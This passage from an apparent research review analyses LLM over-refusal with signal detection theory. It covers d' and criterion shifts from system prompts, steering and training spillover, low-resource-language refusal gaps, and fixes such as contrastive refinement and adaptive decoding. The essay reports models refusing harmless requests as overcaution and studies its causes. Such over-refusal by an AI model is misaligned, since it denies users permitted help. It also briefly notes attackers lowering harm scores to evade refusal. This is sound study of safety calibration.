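A safety margin, as a deliberate allowance for the estimator's mistakes, belongs partly in the first row and partly in the second.

The first prediction can also fail if the assistant doesn't act on the better estimate. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an assistant's first reply against a separate harm score. If the assistant answered a request that scores as harmful, the system substitutes a fixed refusal, which always works. If it refused a request that scores as harmless, the system asks it to try again, and it may refuse again. The system therefore corrects a share ρq of false refusals, where q is the share it identifies and ρ is the chance that the second attempt produces an answer. If the system identified every false refusal and ρ were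 0.7, 30% of them would remain, and an observer could easily mistake those for policy.

### What two error rates can show

Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The earlier formulas give a d' of about 2.5 and a criterion of −0.4. The table shows three ways to reduce the false refusals.

| Change | d' | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
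| None | 2.5 | 95% | 20% |
| Higher threshold only | 2.5 | 80% | 5% |
| Better estimator, same detection rate | 3.3 | 95% | 5% |
| Better estimator, same k | 3.3 | 97% | 9% |

Raising the threshold lets through four times as many harmful requests. Reaching 5% false refusals without letting more of them through requires a better estimator, with a d' of about 3.3.

The last row keeps the developer's priorities fixed. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the original threshold is the best choice for a developer who considers missing a harmful request about 2,700 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. With the better estimator, the same developer would choose a threshold that refuses 9% of harmless requests instead of 20%. At least 11 of the original 20 percentage points therefore came from avoidable error. The other nine could come from strictness, from intent that can't be read from the request,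 or from error that the new estimator still makes.

The two rates alone can't identify the kind of error, because random error, systematic error and unreadable intent can all produce the same d'.

You also can't tell from one pair of rates whether harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains how to check this by treating each confidence level as a separate threshold, which gives several points on the ROC curve. In the example above, if harmful scores were 1.5 times as spread out as harmless ones, the higher threshold would reduce detection to 87%, not 80%.

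### How system prompts change refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether instructions change a model's ability to tell requests apart or only its readiness to refuse. They gave 13 models the same user requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. These included instructions to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests and to ask about unclear ones.

The kind of prompt affected the criterion much more than d'. Its partial η² (eta squared), the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was .286 for the criterion and .080 for d'. The average criterion fell from 0.55 with prompts that asked for direct answers to 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.46 under both prompts, this change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 82% and of harmless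 ones from 3.7% to 6.3%.

More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse but did not significantly change d'. A company that adds a line such as "if unsure, refuse" to its system prompt should therefore expect more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt for both measures. The ten open models all received the same 850 requests, and their d' ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. To catch 95% of harmful requests, the DeepSeek model would have to refuse about 75% of harmless ones and Gemma about 8%, a difference too large to come from the threshold alone.

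The results for the three frontier models are much less certain because each received only 28 to 30 requests. Of the 28 requests that every model received, eight were unsafe, so changing the answer to one of those eight moves the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. On those 28 requests, prompts still affected the criterion more than d' (.215 versus .060).

Labelling is another weakness. The judge model was given only the replies, and a human rater agreed with 72 of its 105 labels on the frontier models' replies. The analysis also counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so a model could handle a harmful request well and still be marked wrong. Because the researchers changed the prompts on purpose, the study shows how easily a developer can make a model stricter, but it doesn't show how many existing false refusals come from strictness.

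Changing a model's internal activations has a similar effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations along any of several directions linked to refusal increased both correct and false refusals.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated sensitivity, their counterpart of d', from the criterion in a test unrelated to harm. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule computed how much each action would help. Pushing the activations of several models towards "yes" changed their criterion, and training a model to imitate its own altered copy made the change permanent. Neither step significantly changed sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion.

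Most of the models with a reliably measured criterion answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Model size did not determine this, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of the neutral point. A cautious criterion does not prove that anyone chose it.

### Random or systematic error inside the model

Most studies of models' internal activations suggest that false refusals come more from systematic error than from random error.

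Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers on three models' activations to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The classifiers did this well, but when applied to 100 harmless prompts of the kind models tend to refuse, they erred in the same direction, treating these prompts like the malicious ones. The classifiers may have learned to recognise alarming topics, however, so the result doesn't prove that the models lacked the information to tell the harmless prompts from the malicious ones.

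Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found signs that this information can be present in a model's earlier layers and weaken in later ones. In plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations, harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped after that.

They also looked for the reason that models refuse look-alikes even after training on correct labels. Each training example changes the model's weights in some direction, given by its gradient. Harmful examples all teach refusal, so their gradients are similar and their effects add up. Let m be how strongly the model prefers refusing a particular look-alike to answering it, measured as a difference in log-probability. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes m by about

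η (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

where g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse or answer the look-alike, and g_harmful is the average gradient of the harmful examples. Chen and colleagues found that g_harmful was more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer. Training on harmful requests can therefore increase refusals of look-alikes even if every label is correct. In one of their tests, ordinary training that included 100 correctly labelled look-alikes raised Gemma-7B's refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts from 38% to 42%.

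Lu and colleagues observed the same spillover on a request with no alarming words. Early in safety training, their smallest model had up to about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms. This is also systematic error, because training moved the probabilities in one direction.

Refusal may also depend on something other than the model's best estimate of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that activations in GPT-OSS separated harmful from harmless prompts with a d' of 5.01. The direction that encoded harm was nearly unrelated to the one linked to refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 would mean the same direction).

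The same kind of gap can make a model too permissive. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English but only 43.9% in languages with little online text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The models' activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of those languages, but the harm scores were lower overall, so fewer harmful prompts scored high enough to trigger refusal. Random error would not produce such a uniform shift, and a few labelled examples in the new language were often enough to correct a classifier's threshold.

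The evidence on where errors occur is harder to interpret. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that wrongly refused prompts often lie near the boundary between the prompts a model treats as safe and unsafe. Random error would produce this pattern, because a small error is enough to change a decision there, but so would a boundary in slightly the wrong place. The refused prompts also formed a distinct cluster, which fits systematic error better than random error.

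Repeating the same request can distinguish estimation error from deliberate strictness more directly. Larsen found that decisions were slightly more stable for harmful prompts with words such as "kill" or "bomb" (a correlation of 0.18). If this also holds for harmless prompts, refusals triggered by such words are mostly consistent mistakes.

But this research may exaggerate the share of systematic error. Several of these studies take their harmless prompts from collections such as OR-Bench's hard subset, which contain prompts chosen because several models refused them. Choosing prompts this way favours mistakes that models share and leaves out most of the random ones.

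### Repairs that reduce false refusals without more misses

Two methods reduced false refusals with little or no loss of detection. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage called contrastive refinement, which pushes apart the model's representations of toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) changed how the model chooses its first words without changing its weights.

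Adaptive decoding runs the model with and without a system prompt that tells it to refuse, then compares the two runs to find which words the prompt makes more likely. If the model would confidently begin its response the same way without the prompt, the method makes those words more likely still. Otherwise it makes them less likely, so a hesitant refusal tends to become an answer.

The table compares contrastive refinement with ordinary safety training, and compares the decoding methods with the unmodified model. The d' values are calculated from the two rates. For contrastive refinement, "harmful handled safely" includes any safe reply, so its d' is approximate.

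| Method and model | Harmless refused | Harmful handled safely | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% | 1.2 → 2.1 |
| Contrastive refinement, LLaMA-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% | 1.7 → 2.4 |
| Adaptive decoding, Llama3-8B | 33% → 17% | 99.3% → 99.1% | 2.9 → 3.3 |
| Adaptive decoding, Gemma2-9B | 41% → 33% | 99.7% → 99.9% | 3.0 → 3.5 |
| Adaptive decoding, Qwen3-8B | 15% → 8% | 99.4% → 99.7% | 3.6 → 4.1 |
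| Always suppressing refusal words, Llama3-8B | 33% → 20% | 99.3% → 91.5% | 2.9 → 2.2 |

Raising the threshold alone could not have produced the results in the first five rows. For LLaMA-3-8B, it would have reduced the share of harmful prompts handled safely to about 75%, but the actual share was 91%. In the last row, an older decoding method suppressed refusals for every request, and the model answered many more harmful ones.

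Neither repair used information about the sender or permitted a new topic, so many of the false refusals the repairs removed must have been errors the model could have avoided.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Chen and colleagues retrained contrastive refinement on their own data and got mixed results. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced Gemma-7B's refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts from 42% to 37% but raised them on XSTest's safe prompts from 19% to 28%. The model also handled fewer harmful requests safely. In the adaptive decoding tests, the unmodified models already refused over 99% of the harmful prompts, so the results reveal little about how the method would perform against harder attacks.

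### The objection from catastrophic stakes

A developer worried about biological weapons could accept all this evidence and still defend a very cautious system. A user who gets a false refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack. Attackers also adapt by searching for harmful requests that the estimator scores too low, so tests on ordinary harmful requests overstate how well the system protects against them. A wide safety margin might then be right even if nearly everyone it blocks is harmless.

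High stakes justify a large k. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving safety 70 to 90% of the weight in high-risk uses such as healthcare, and the remainder to avoiding false refusals. These weights apply to error rates, so they are stricter than they sound. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, equal weights already make missing one harmful request as bad as about 10,000 false refusals, and a 90% weight on safety raises that to about 90,000.

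But the stakes alone don't determine how wide the margin should be. Suppose harmful requests have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of s, and attackers can lower their scores by a. To catch a share H of them, the threshold has to be below the average harmful score by

z(H) × s + a

Raising the required detection rate from 99% to 99.99% increases z(H) from 2.33 to 3.72. If s and a are both 1, the distance grows from 3.3 to 4.7. An estimator with half the s and half the a would need a distance of only 2.4 at 99.99%, less than the original estimator needed at 99%. Higher stakes therefore increase both the burden that the estimator's errors place on harmless users and the value of a better estimator.

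This reply has two limits. When harmful and harmless senders write the same text, a better estimator can't narrow the margin. Developers also may not know s and a for attacks that nobody has tried, so a margin for unknown error is a reasonable precaution. That margin is still a response to uncertainty about the estimator, and testing by skilled attackers can reduce some of that uncertainty.

The objection is also much weaker for ordinary requests. If a question about a Python process has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to harm, refusing it makes sense only if answering a harmful question is about a million times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

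### An experiment to separate the causes

No study described here varies all four causes separately in one system, but an experimenter could, starting with a guard model that accepts a written policy.

The first step is to write down the rules and k, and have a panel of experts estimate the probability of harm for each test request from its text alone. The requests should come in matched sets of four, like those Dong and colleagues built for tools. One set could pair each of two tasks, unlocking a phone and wiping a laptop, with a user who owns the device and a user who has stolen it. A system that reacts only to the topic would treat the owner and the thief alike.

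The experimenter would then make these changes and record both error rates after each:

1. Average the system's scores over 20 wordings of each request. False refusals that disappear came from random error.
2. Replace the averaged scores with the panel's estimates, keeping the rules and k. Further refusals that disappear came from systematic error, apart from any random error that averaging left behind.
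3. Add verified information about the sender. Refusals that now disappear came from unreadable intent.
4. Lower k, then separately lift the rule against a topic. Refusals that disappear came from the threshold in the first case and the rule in the second.

Some refusals have two causes, so the order in which the changes are made affects how many refusals each change appears to explain. Testing the changes in different combinations would reveal this overlap.

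The experimenter should also reverse the question, asking on some trials whether to allow a request and on others whether to block it. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, the apparent caution of four of the 16 models they tested was mostly a preference for answering "no". Such a preference can look like either a strict policy or an overestimate of harm.

Measuring the effect on misses would take a larger sample than measuring the effect on false refusals. In the earlier example, a better estimator with the same k reduced false refusals from 20% to 9% and raised detection from 95% to 97%. With separate samples before and after the change, about 160 harmless requests in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop in false refusals at the usual 5% significance level. The same chance of detecting the drop in misses would require roughly 1,000 harmful requests in each.
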